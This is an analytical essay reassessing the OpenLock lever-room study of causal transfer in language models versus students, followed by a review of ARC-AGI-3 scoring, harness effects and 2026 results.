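The first experiment used rooms with four active levers and allowed 30 attempts, as in the student experiment. Each model played about 30 separate rooms of each structure. In the text version, the prompt gave the position, colour and state of every lever, all the actions so far and their results, and the number of solutions left to find. In the image version, pictures replaced the descriptions and the feedback. A combined version gave the model all the text and the pictures. DeepSeek-V3.2 played only in text.

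| Solver | Input | Found all three, common cause | Found all three, common effect | Average attempts, common cause | Average attempts, common effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no practice | Screen | 65% | 65% | 19.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Text | 100% | 100% | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Both | 100% | 100% | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Images | 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 12.3 |
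| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Text | 68% | 87% | 16.9 | 14.6 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Both | 87% | 93% | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Images | 45% | 65% | 22.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Text | 100% | 67% | 11.8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Both | 67% | 50% | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Images | 39% | 10% | 26.1 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Text | 97% | 86% | 18.6 | 20.1 |

Unfinished runs seem to count as 30 attempts, so the averages combine speed with success.

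In text, three of the models needed significantly fewer attempts than the students, and DeepSeek needed about as many. Gemini averaged 9.1 attempts over the two structures, less than half the students' 20.7. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models had a complete written record of their attempts, while the students had to remember theirs. But the results still show that these models could search a lever room competently, which matters for the argument about transfer.

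### Did pictures get in the way?

Adding pictures to the text raised GPT-5.2's average from 15.8 attempts to 24.1. The text was still there, so missing information can't explain the increase. With pictures alone, GPT-5.2 found all three solutions in only a quarter of its rooms, compared with five sixths in text.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant visual details compete with the reasoning, and that models rely on "symbolic processing" whereas people select what matters from what they see. This explanation fits GPT-5.2 better than the other models. Gemini solved every room in every version and needed only about one extra attempt when it got pictures as well as text. Claude's success rate rose from 77% with text alone to 90% with both, though a difference of that size could just barely be due to chance.

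The claim about people is untested, since no student played the text version. We don't know whether people would find a written list of lever positions easier or harder than the screen.

GPT-5.2's trouble may also have more mundane causes. It may have misread which lever had moved, or the pictures may have made the prompt long and awkward to use. An experimenter could check the first by showing the model each picture and asking which levers had changed, and the second by attaching pictures irrelevant to the room. Without such checks, we can't tell whether a failure with images comes from seeing, remembering or reasoning. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) faced the same problem with mazes. Two newer models solved 18 of 100 mazes from pictures, but none that contained a switch, and the study proposes rebuilding the same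 mazes in text to separate perception from planning. The lever experiment already has a text version, in which GPT-5.2 could usually solve the puzzle.

### The argument from delayed transfer

In the second experiment, Xiang and colleagues added the three solutions of an earlier room to the prompt. The earlier room had the same structure as the new one, but its levers were in different places. One solution might be to push the lower-left lever, then the upper-left lever, and then try the door. Each model again played about 30 rooms of each structure, and the researchers compared the results with those from the text version of the first experiment. They also compared students who had practised on three-lever rooms with students who had not.

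The last column of the table gives the range of true savings that would fit the data reasonably well (a 95% confidence interval), calculated from the published averages and spreads. A negative number means extra attempts.

| Solver | Attempts without earlier room | Attempts with earlier room | Improvement | Plausible range of attempts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20.66 | 13.85 | +33.0% | 3.8 to 9.8 |
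| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | +19.3% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | +17.9% | −0.4 to 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | +10.5% | −0.2 to 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | −10.5% | −4.7 to 1.3 |

Only the students and Gemini improved significantly, but the main argument is about when the improvement came. Students who had practised found their first solution after 4.99 attempts on average, compared with 8.97 for those who hadn't. None of the four models found its first solution significantly faster with the list than without it. Comparing 60 runs with the list to 60 without would have detected a gain as large as the students', relative to the spread of results, more than nine times out of ten.

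Gemini's gain came on the second solution, which took 3.30 attempts without the list and 1.13 with it. DeepSeek also found the second solution sooner with the list, after 5.57 attempts instead of 7.52. GPT-5.2 and Claude showed no significant gain on the second solution either.

Xiang and colleagues make a reasonable case that this matters. The models could search a room at least as well as the students, so poor searching doesn't explain why the list failed to help at first. Forgetting doesn't explain it either, because the models had the old solutions in front of them. A person who understands how these rooms work seems to apply that knowledge to a new room from the start, whereas a model seems to need one success there before it can match the old roles to the new levers. The researchers call human transfer "prospective" and the models' transfer "retrospective". They regard the gap as a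 difference in kind that more scale or data won't close, and they write that OpenLock "dissociates genuine abstraction from context-bound pattern matching", which in their view static benchmarks can't do.

They concede that in-context learning, a model's general ability to adapt to its prompt, could explain part of the delay. The experiment doesn't support their remark about scale, because it didn't vary model size or the amount of training.

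### What is structure worth before the first solution?

Suppose you know that one of the four grey levers in a new room unlocks the other three. You don't know which one, so knowing this structure can't improve your choice until you have pushed a lever and seen the result.

It can help a little after a failure. To see how much, take a simplified solver who pushes two levers, tries the door and notices only whether it opened, whereas real players also see which levers moved. As we saw, trying pairs at random without repeats takes an average of 10.75 tries to find the first solution among all 42 ordered pairs of levers, or 3.25 among the 12 pairs of grey ones.

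If the solver knows that the room has a common cause, it knows that the three winning pairs all begin with the same lever. With only grey levers in play, each failure rules out the lever that was pushed first. The solver is equally likely to find the right one on try one, two, three or four, so it needs 2.5 tries on average. With all seven levers in play, a failure doesn't rule out the first lever, because the solver may have begun with the right lever and then pushed a white one. Its best plan is to begin once with each lever before repeating any, which takes 9.25 tries on average. For a common effect, the winning pairs all end with the same lever, and the averages are the same.

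| | Structure unknown | Structure known |
|---|---|---|
| Tries any of the seven levers | 10.75 | 9.25 |
| Tries only grey levers | 3.25 | 2.5 |

So learning to push only grey levers saves 7.5 attempts, while learning the structure saves at most 1.5. Practice saved the students about four attempts, which the colour rule could fully account for but the structure probably couldn't.

These figures are only a rough guide to what people do. Students watched the levers move, and some must have repeated failed attempts. Knowing the structure might help a disorganised searcher more than it helps the systematic one in the calculation.

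The list didn't give the models the colour rule. Xiang and colleagues' sample solution names the levers by position and doesn't mention colour, and they write that colours could differ between the old room and the new one. In the student experiment, grey levers were active in every room, so the students' early advantage may well have come from a surface feature. If so, the result that is supposed to show human abstraction partly reflects context-bound pattern matching, and the models lacked the same advantage because they weren't given this cue.

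The best model, Gemini, also had less to gain. Without any list, it found its first solution after 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than the students needed after six practice rooms.

Existing data should be enough to test the colour explanation in people. In *Human Causal Transfer*, half of the practised students had trained on the other structure, with the same grey and white levers. The statistics in the later paper imply that its practised group contained 80 students, presumably the half who had trained on the same structure. If structure helped them find the first solution, they should have found it sooner than the 80 who trained on the other structure. If colour was responsible, the two halves should have been about equally quick. The published results for these groups cover only the total number of attempts, but the original records should show how quickly each half found the first solution.

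### What is it worth afterwards?

Knowing the structure becomes useful once you have found the first solution. Suppose the door opens after you move the top lever and then the left one. Without knowing the structure, you can't tell which of the two levers to keep. If you know that the room has a common cause, you keep the top lever and change the other, and every remaining solution should take exactly one attempt.

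Gemini's results with the list are very close to this. Its second solution took 1.13 attempts on average. The averages cover the same number of runs, so we can roughly work out the others by subtraction. Without the list, the first two solutions took 8.05 of its 9.08 attempts, which leaves 1.03 for the third. With the list, the first and third together took 6.20. The third must have taken at least one attempt, so the first took at most 5.20.

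| Gemini-3-Flash, text | First solution | Second solution | Third solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 4.75 | 3.30 | 1.03 |
| With the list | at most 5.20 | 1.13 | at least 1 |
| Least possible, once the structure is known | depends on search | 1 | 1 |

The list removed almost all the waste where knowing the structure helps most, and didn't help where knowing it makes little difference. We'd expect this from a solver who learned the structure from the list and applied it to new levers. "Retrospective" is a fair description of the timing, but it doesn't imply a weaker kind of knowledge, because even a solver with a perfect grasp of the structure would have to wait for a success before using it this way.

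This doesn't prove abstraction. Gemini may have learnt something more general from the list, for example that solutions to these rooms share a lever. That would help with both structures, but it wouldn't identify which of the two levers to keep, and Gemini seems to have chosen correctly nearly every time. Testing Gemini with a list from a room with the *other* structure would show which explanation is right, but the study describes no such condition. The student experiment had one, and it provided the best evidence that people had learnt anything about structure.

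The other models look much less impressive. DeepSeek found its second solution sooner with the list, but it still took 5.57 attempts, more than the 3.25 a random search of the grey levers would need, so the list didn't give it a reliable grasp of how the room worked. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with the list than without it, perhaps by chance or because it tried the old positions in the new room. Its plausible range rules out a saving of more than about 9%, so it does differ from people here.

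Gemini's result is also relevant to the claim about static benchmarks, because a written question could provide the same evidence. The question would list the three solutions from the old room, give one solution from the new room, say which levers in the new room are grey, and ask for another solution. A solver could answer by understanding the structure, but not by remembering only the old positions. The model had to act to find the first solution, but the best evidence of transfer comes from a later part of the experiment, which would still work if the model were given that solution.

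### Is a list of solutions the same as practice?

The comparison between the students and the models is hard to interpret because the students had played six rooms, while the models had read about one room. This difference could favour either group.

A model with the list had an easier task in one respect, because the list supplied every solution. But the list left out failed attempts, so the model had no information about which levers had stayed still in the old room or what happened when someone pushed the right levers in the wrong order. The model also had only one example, and Gick and Holyoak found that people seldom extract the general pattern from a single story. The students could notice what stayed the same across six rooms.

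Newer models provide some evidence that records of success alone are a poor way to pass on experience. In the text games that Li and colleagues designed, Claude Opus 5 improved by 2.87 points per episode when its prompt contained the complete record of earlier episodes, including failures, but by only 0.43 when it contained just routines extracted from successful episodes. Kimi K3 showed the same pattern, improving by 4.69 points with the complete record and 0.62 with the routines. The second method also condensed the record, so the missing failures may not explain the whole difference.

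The prompt also may not have made clear that the models should use the list. The study reports that the old room had the same structure, but not whether the prompt included this information. Without it, a model may reasonably treat the list as background, just as many of Catrambone and Holyoak's students didn't think of the helpful stories until they got a hint.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its tests. Models play a series of games that share a hidden regularity. In one series, the model has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always either 137 or 793. At first, it makes sense to keep halving the range, which takes up to ten guesses. After a few games, a model that has learned the regularity should try only those two numbers. One version of the prompt doesn't mention the regularity, another hints that there may be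 one, and a third describes it in full.

The three models tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) sometimes didn't look for anything the games had in common, sometimes recognised the regularity but didn't act on it reliably, and sometimes relied too heavily on information in the prompt and played worse. Any of these failures could produce the same total score. Running the lever experiment with the three kinds of prompt would show whether GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek failed to understand the list or didn't realise it was relevant.

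The comparison with the students would be closer if the models played six three-lever rooms themselves, with the full record kept in the prompt, before attempting the four-lever room. The current experiment tests whether a model can use a written description of structure, not whether it can carry over structure it discovered by acting, which is the ability an interactive benchmark is best suited to measure.

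### How much can we read into the missing gains?

Claude improved by 17.9% and Gemini by 19.3%, but only Gemini's gain was statistically significant, because Claude's results varied much more from run to run. Claude's improvement was about 0.31 standard deviations. If that is the true effect size, an experiment with about 60 runs per condition would detect it only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 160 runs per condition.

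The result therefore leaves it largely unclear whether Claude transfers structure between rooms. The plausible range for Claude runs from a small loss to a saving of 6.1 attempts (39%), which is more than the students' average saving. The researchers don't test whether people improved more than Claude did. A comparison of the attempts saved, using the published figures, falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ .07).

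The same reasoning narrows the apparent gap between Gemini's total and people's. Finding three solutions takes at least three attempts. If we count only the attempts above that minimum, the students saved 39% and Gemini saved 29%.

None of this explains away the first-solution result for the models, which had enough runs to reveal a gain as large as the students'. But neither the model data nor the student data could reliably reveal a gain as small as structure alone would produce. Given the number of students in the comparison and the spread of their results, a true saving of three quarters of an attempt would reach significance only about one time in ten.

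### Two other contrasts with people

Xiang and colleagues also report that every model did better on one structure than the other, and that people did not. They suggest that models learn a preferred direction of reasoning from their training text, whereas an abstract idea of cause wouldn't favour either direction.

The claim about people conflicts with *Human Causal Transfer*, where the practised students clearly had more trouble with common effect. The program that Edmonds and colleagues wrote also had more trouble with it, although it started with diagrams of both structures. We therefore can't conclude that a solver lacks abstract structure because it finds one of the two harder.

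The newer study's results don't support a sharp contrast either. Gemini needed 1.9 more attempts for common effect than for common cause, a difference that was significant because its runs were so consistent. The students' difference was larger, at 2.6 attempts, but not significant. GPT-5.2 needed nearly eight more attempts, a much bigger gap than the students' but in the same direction.

Claude was the exception, doing better on common effect in all three versions of the room. The difference in attempts wasn't significant in the text version, but across all three versions Claude found every solution in 81% of the common-effect rooms and 66% of the common-cause rooms, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. No group of students showed this pattern, and nobody has explained it.

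The researchers interpret a sharp fall in attempts from the first solution to the second as sudden insight into the structure, and a gentle fall as gradual statistical adjustment. Students who found all three solutions needed 7.37 attempts for the first and 3.65 for the second. Claude's attempts fell from 7.19 to 2.62, and Gemini's fell more gently, from 4.75 to 3.30.

But someone who learns during the first search that white levers never move would also show a sharp fall in attempts. Trying grey pairs at random would then find the next solution in 3.25 attempts on average, slightly fewer than the students needed. Gemini needed fewer attempts at the start, so its count had less room to fall. The number of attempts can't distinguish sudden insight from learning that some levers are useless. The order of the attempts might distinguish them, because a solver who has understood a common cause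 should keep the first lever and change only the second.

### What do newer models do?

No one seems to have published a repeat of the lever experiment with newer models, although the makers of all four original models have released successors. The closest evidence comes from studies of a similar question that used different puzzles.

Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and other agents on games that stayed the same and games where only the surface changed.

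| Agent | Points gained per episode, same game | Points gained per episode, changed surface |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Changing the surface made no apparent difference to Qwen, but the two Gemini models' rate of improvement fell by between a third and a half. In the logs, some agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed, which is a clear case of context-bound pattern matching.

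The last two rows suggest that such results may depend on the harness as well as the model. With the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.6-SOL's improvement halved when the surface changed, but with the Codex harness it didn't fall at all. Each figure rests on only three trials per game, and the model scored higher overall in Codex, which may have left it less to gain in the unchanged games. Still, two researchers who each used a different harness could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. The lever study used only one set-up per version of the room, so its results could also depend on the set-up.

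These games have no condition with a different rule, so some of the improvement could come from getting better at the format. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) includes a control for that. Its agents investigate simulated systems, such as two populations that compete for food, by running experiments on a limited budget. They then write a small program to predict the results of experiments they haven't seen. To test transfer, the researchers gave a fresh copy of the agent a program from one system and asked it to investigate a second system that shared a mechanism with the first. They also used a control system that differed from the second only in lacking that mechanism.

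| | Solved the related system | Solved the control system |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a correct program | 15 of 42 (36%) | 2 of 42 (5%) |
| Agents without one | 5 of 64 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The benefit of the program probably came from the shared mechanism, because the program hardly helped with the control system. If it had helped only as an example of how to write an answer, it should have helped there too. Model strength could also explain some of the benefit. Some agents had a correct program because an earlier copy of the same model had worked it out, so that group probably contains more of the stronger models. Stronger models should also have done better on the control system, and there was little sign of that, but so few agents solved it that a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

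The study covered nine models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It is better evidence than the lever experiment that current models can reuse a mechanism in a new system, at least when they have it in writing. It also shows that they often can't, since nearly two thirds of the investigations that began with a correct program still failed. It does not measure timing, because the score depends only on the final program.

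### What would a better lever experiment look like?

These doubts about the comparison with people don't affect the findings that models search well in text, that GPT-5.2 struggles with pictures and that Gemini makes good use of a list of solutions. Testing the claim that people and models represent structure differently requires a different experiment.

The most important addition is a list from a room with the wrong structure. After finding its first solution, a solver that has narrowed the room to either a common cause or a common effect must choose which lever to keep. If it follows a list with the right structure, it finds the second solution in one attempt. If it follows a list with the wrong structure, it keeps the wrong lever and needs two attempts. With no list, it has to guess and needs 1.5 attempts on average. If the list helps only by showing what a solution looks like, right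 and wrong lists should work equally well. Gemini's second-solution results with the list were so consistent (a standard deviation of 0.39) that 60 runs should easily reveal a difference of a whole attempt, but Claude would need more runs.

Colour is also a problem, and the simplest fix is to tell both the students and the models which four levers are active. They would then all start with 12 possible pairs, and practice could no longer help by teaching them to ignore the other three levers.

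Even with these changes, OpenLock would be a poor test of prospective transfer, because the structure can't guide the first push. The any-or-all lever room is better. Suppose that in every room so far, the light has come on only when two particular levers were down together. A solver that has learned this should begin the next room by putting two levers down, because one lever alone can't turn on the light. Without that knowledge, it would have no reason to prefer two levers to one, since the two tests are equally informative to a solver that knows nothing about the rule. Over many rooms, the first move would then show whether the solver had carried the structure over, before any success in the new room could have reminded it.

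## What happened when models played games with no instructions?

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a collection of small video games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The best models scored below 1% at launch, and in September one scored 99.9%. Part of that rise came from a harness that let models keep their earlier reasoning, but scores also rose steeply without it, and the best score without it is now 81.2%. The rise is hard to interpret as evidence of abstraction because the benchmark leaves out the comparison that would test abstraction most directly.

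### What are the games like?

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. The ARC Prize Foundation's prompt contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win.", whereas OpenLock's players knew that they had to open a door and how many solutions were left.

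Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learnt so far. The designers rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful behaviour, and avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

They also try to make every game different from the others. They consider two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The two lever rooms with the same structure and different colours would fail this check. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore show whether a system finds a new structure and builds on it from level to level, but by design it does not test whether the system recognises an old structure in a new game.

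Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning the Foundation uses them to test models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for the competition. The hidden games are harder, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones.

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The human score of 100% in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that people can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored only 48%.

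### How does the scoring work?

The score for a level depends on action efficiency:

*level score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the model needs)²*

If a person needs 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model gets (20/40)², or 25%. With 60 actions it would get 11%, and with 100 it would get 4%. The Foundation stops a run at about that point, when the model has taken five times the human median number of actions. A model that uses fewer actions than people can earn a small bonus on a level, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%.

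The "person" in the formula is the median tester among those who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect the comparison. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower a model's score, however long it takes.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that takes twice as many actions to reach the same point scores 10%. A low overall score is hard to interpret because a model could score 7.8% either by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as people, or by matching people in one game out of 13 and scoring zero in the rest.

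The Foundation squares the ratio to penalise blind search, which had done well in a preview competition in 2025. The winning entry, from the team Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% using a small neural network that learnt which actions would change the picture. Like the runner-up, it tried as many possibilities as it could, hoping to hit a winning combination. For the full benchmark, the Foundation also ran automated checks meant to ensure that random play solves a level at most once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

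### What did the first replays show?

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of these two models, along with the reasoning they wrote as they played.

The most common failure was learning what a button did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never worked out that it had to combine these actions, and it scored zero. In the terms used for the lever rooms, it had observed the results of its interventions without inferring the structure that connected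 them.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. In other runs, models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. This is context-bound pattern matching, and it led the models to waste actions testing rules the games didn't have.

In a third group of failures, a model won a level with a false theory and then carried that theory into the next level. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes. Opus kept a version of its old theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

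ARC Prize also reports that Opus 4.7 tended to settle early and confidently on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

The examples are convincing, but the general claims about the two models are less well supported. AI coding tools compared each run with a written strategy for the game, and people then checked the findings. The analysis doesn't give the number of runs that failed in each way. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so the analysts used a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. OpenAI later found a problem with the test itself when it looked at a later model.

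### How much did memory matter?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. The score puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model could finish Pokémon FireRed, so they examined some of its attempts. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but, like the models in Turn On Lights, it had to work out the game again on each turn.

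The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 pictures. People need about 50 actions to finish one of the longer public levels, so a model that played equally well would have lost the earliest pictures by the end of the level.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and it published only the combined effect of the two settings. But it didn't tell the model anything about the games, and it uses both settings in its own products.

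This casts doubt on part of the replay analysis. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning will look as if it can't commit to a theory, because it has to guess again each turn what the game is, and may guess Tetris. GPT-5.5's drifting may have come partly from the harness. Forgetting is less likely to explain Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59, because the model kept a wrong theory and became more confident in it.

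François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but did not object to general settings that every customer can use. He thought different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but that this was acceptable if the Foundation clearly reported the settings and the cost.

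The Foundation now uses two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had proposed. The first major model to show the difference was GPT-6 Astra in September, in results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

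| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning helped a lot under the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has to reconstruct its theory on every turn benefits from more reasoning each time, whereas a model that still has its theory can just use it. Under the Standard harness, the extra reasoning also saved money, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

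TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that, in the published results, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". If "none" means that the model did no private reasoning, most of the adapter's benefit must have come from something other than preserving reasoning, probably the fuller record of what had happened in the game. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the lost reasoning. Switching on one setting at a time would show which mattered more.

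### How far have scores risen?

ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. These are some of them, with scores on the static ARC-AGI-2 for comparison:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
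| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The list mixes scores from the two harnesses. GPT-5.6's score comes from the Standard harness, while GPT-6's matches Astra's result with the adapter, so the widely shared comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% exaggerates the improvement between those two models. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for less than two months.

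Over the same two months, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by only 2.5 points, so the difference seen in the games barely appeared in the static puzzles. One reason is that the static scores were already close to the maximum, perhaps because of training on similar puzzles. But Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, were both further from the maximum, and they scored about two points apart on the static test and 70 points apart in the games. Unless different harnesses explain most of the 70-point gap, the interactive test measures something that the static one misses.

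The Foundation released the results of its annual competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The results also included both kinds of score for several commercial models. Faisal gives only the Standard score for Fable 5.2, so its second score in this table is from the Foundation's list and presumably comes from the adapter.

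| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so the choice of harness decides which model comes first.

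### Is it the model, its memory or the whole system?

The Standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down for later turns, when it will have only those notes to go on. It therefore may not be the purer test of a model, even though it adds so little. Gemini 4 Argon seems much worse than Fable 5.2 at deciding what to write down, although both can solve nearly all the games when they keep their records.

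The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had thought a minute earlier and didn't have to rely on notes. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models with each other, because it gives them all the same minimal interface, although some companies may have trained their models to depend more on features it lacks. Both scores are therefore worth publishing.

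Harnesses that do more than preserve a model's own work are harder to judge. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it first used to speed up software for its chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory, and a supervisor steps in when the agent gets stuck. Together they completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%, whereas Opus 5 had scored about 30% in the Foundation's test.

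That gap doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the Foundation's figure is for the hidden games, which are harder, and the two runs used different reasoning settings. NVIDIA also warns against attributing the gap to its system. Another harness, VISTA, completed all 183 levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions, so AVO's design was not essential to completing them. A perfect score on the public games is also weak evidence of a system's ability, as the ARC Prize Foundation showed by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human games.

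The Foundation had originally argued that scores from special harnesses reflect the designers' intelligence as well as the model's. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to one new game. The evidence is therefore more mixed than the Foundation suggested when it called the results clear evidence that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

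The Duke harness let the model write code to search its own history. In December, Alexis Fox, who helped design the harness, and her co-authors won first place in the Foundation's research paper competition with an approach that Faisal describes in much the same way.

The competition entries show how well a weaker model can perform with such systems. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for up to nine hours, without internet access. The agent tested ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files it could consult later. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

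These kinds of help differ in how much knowledge of a particular game they supply. A memory that returns the model's own conclusions can't supply a rule that the model never found. Neither can Frieder's files, although an instruction to record rejected ideas does supply a method. A replay of human moves supplies all the knowledge needed. The adapter is close to the memory, so Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that the model can work out these games, even though it needed the software around it to get that score.

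Action efficiency is also an incomplete measure here because it leaves out thinking. Astra used fewer moves than the human testers, but its best run cost about $340 per game, assuming it played each of the 55 semi-private games once. The testers earned roughly $13 to $21 per game, including bonuses.

### Can the models now abstract, or are they just good at these games?

Astra's play looks very different from the early replays. ARC Prize reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan moves. Claude Opus 5 did something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers hadn't seen a model do before.

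The ConceptARC results showed that a model doesn't always follow the rule it writes down. In these games, the number of actions provides a further check, because a player with a false rule usually wastes moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, presumably in the runs with the adapter, since a model that did this under the Standard harness would have scored far more than 62.7%. Neither lucky guesses like the one in ka59 nor blind search can explain such a result across whole games, so Astra must have had a usable model of the rules in most of these games.

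As far as anyone knows, it had also never seen the hidden games, which their designers had tried to make unlike the public ones. If abstraction means working out the rules of an unfamiliar game and using them in later, harder levels, the case for it is strong.

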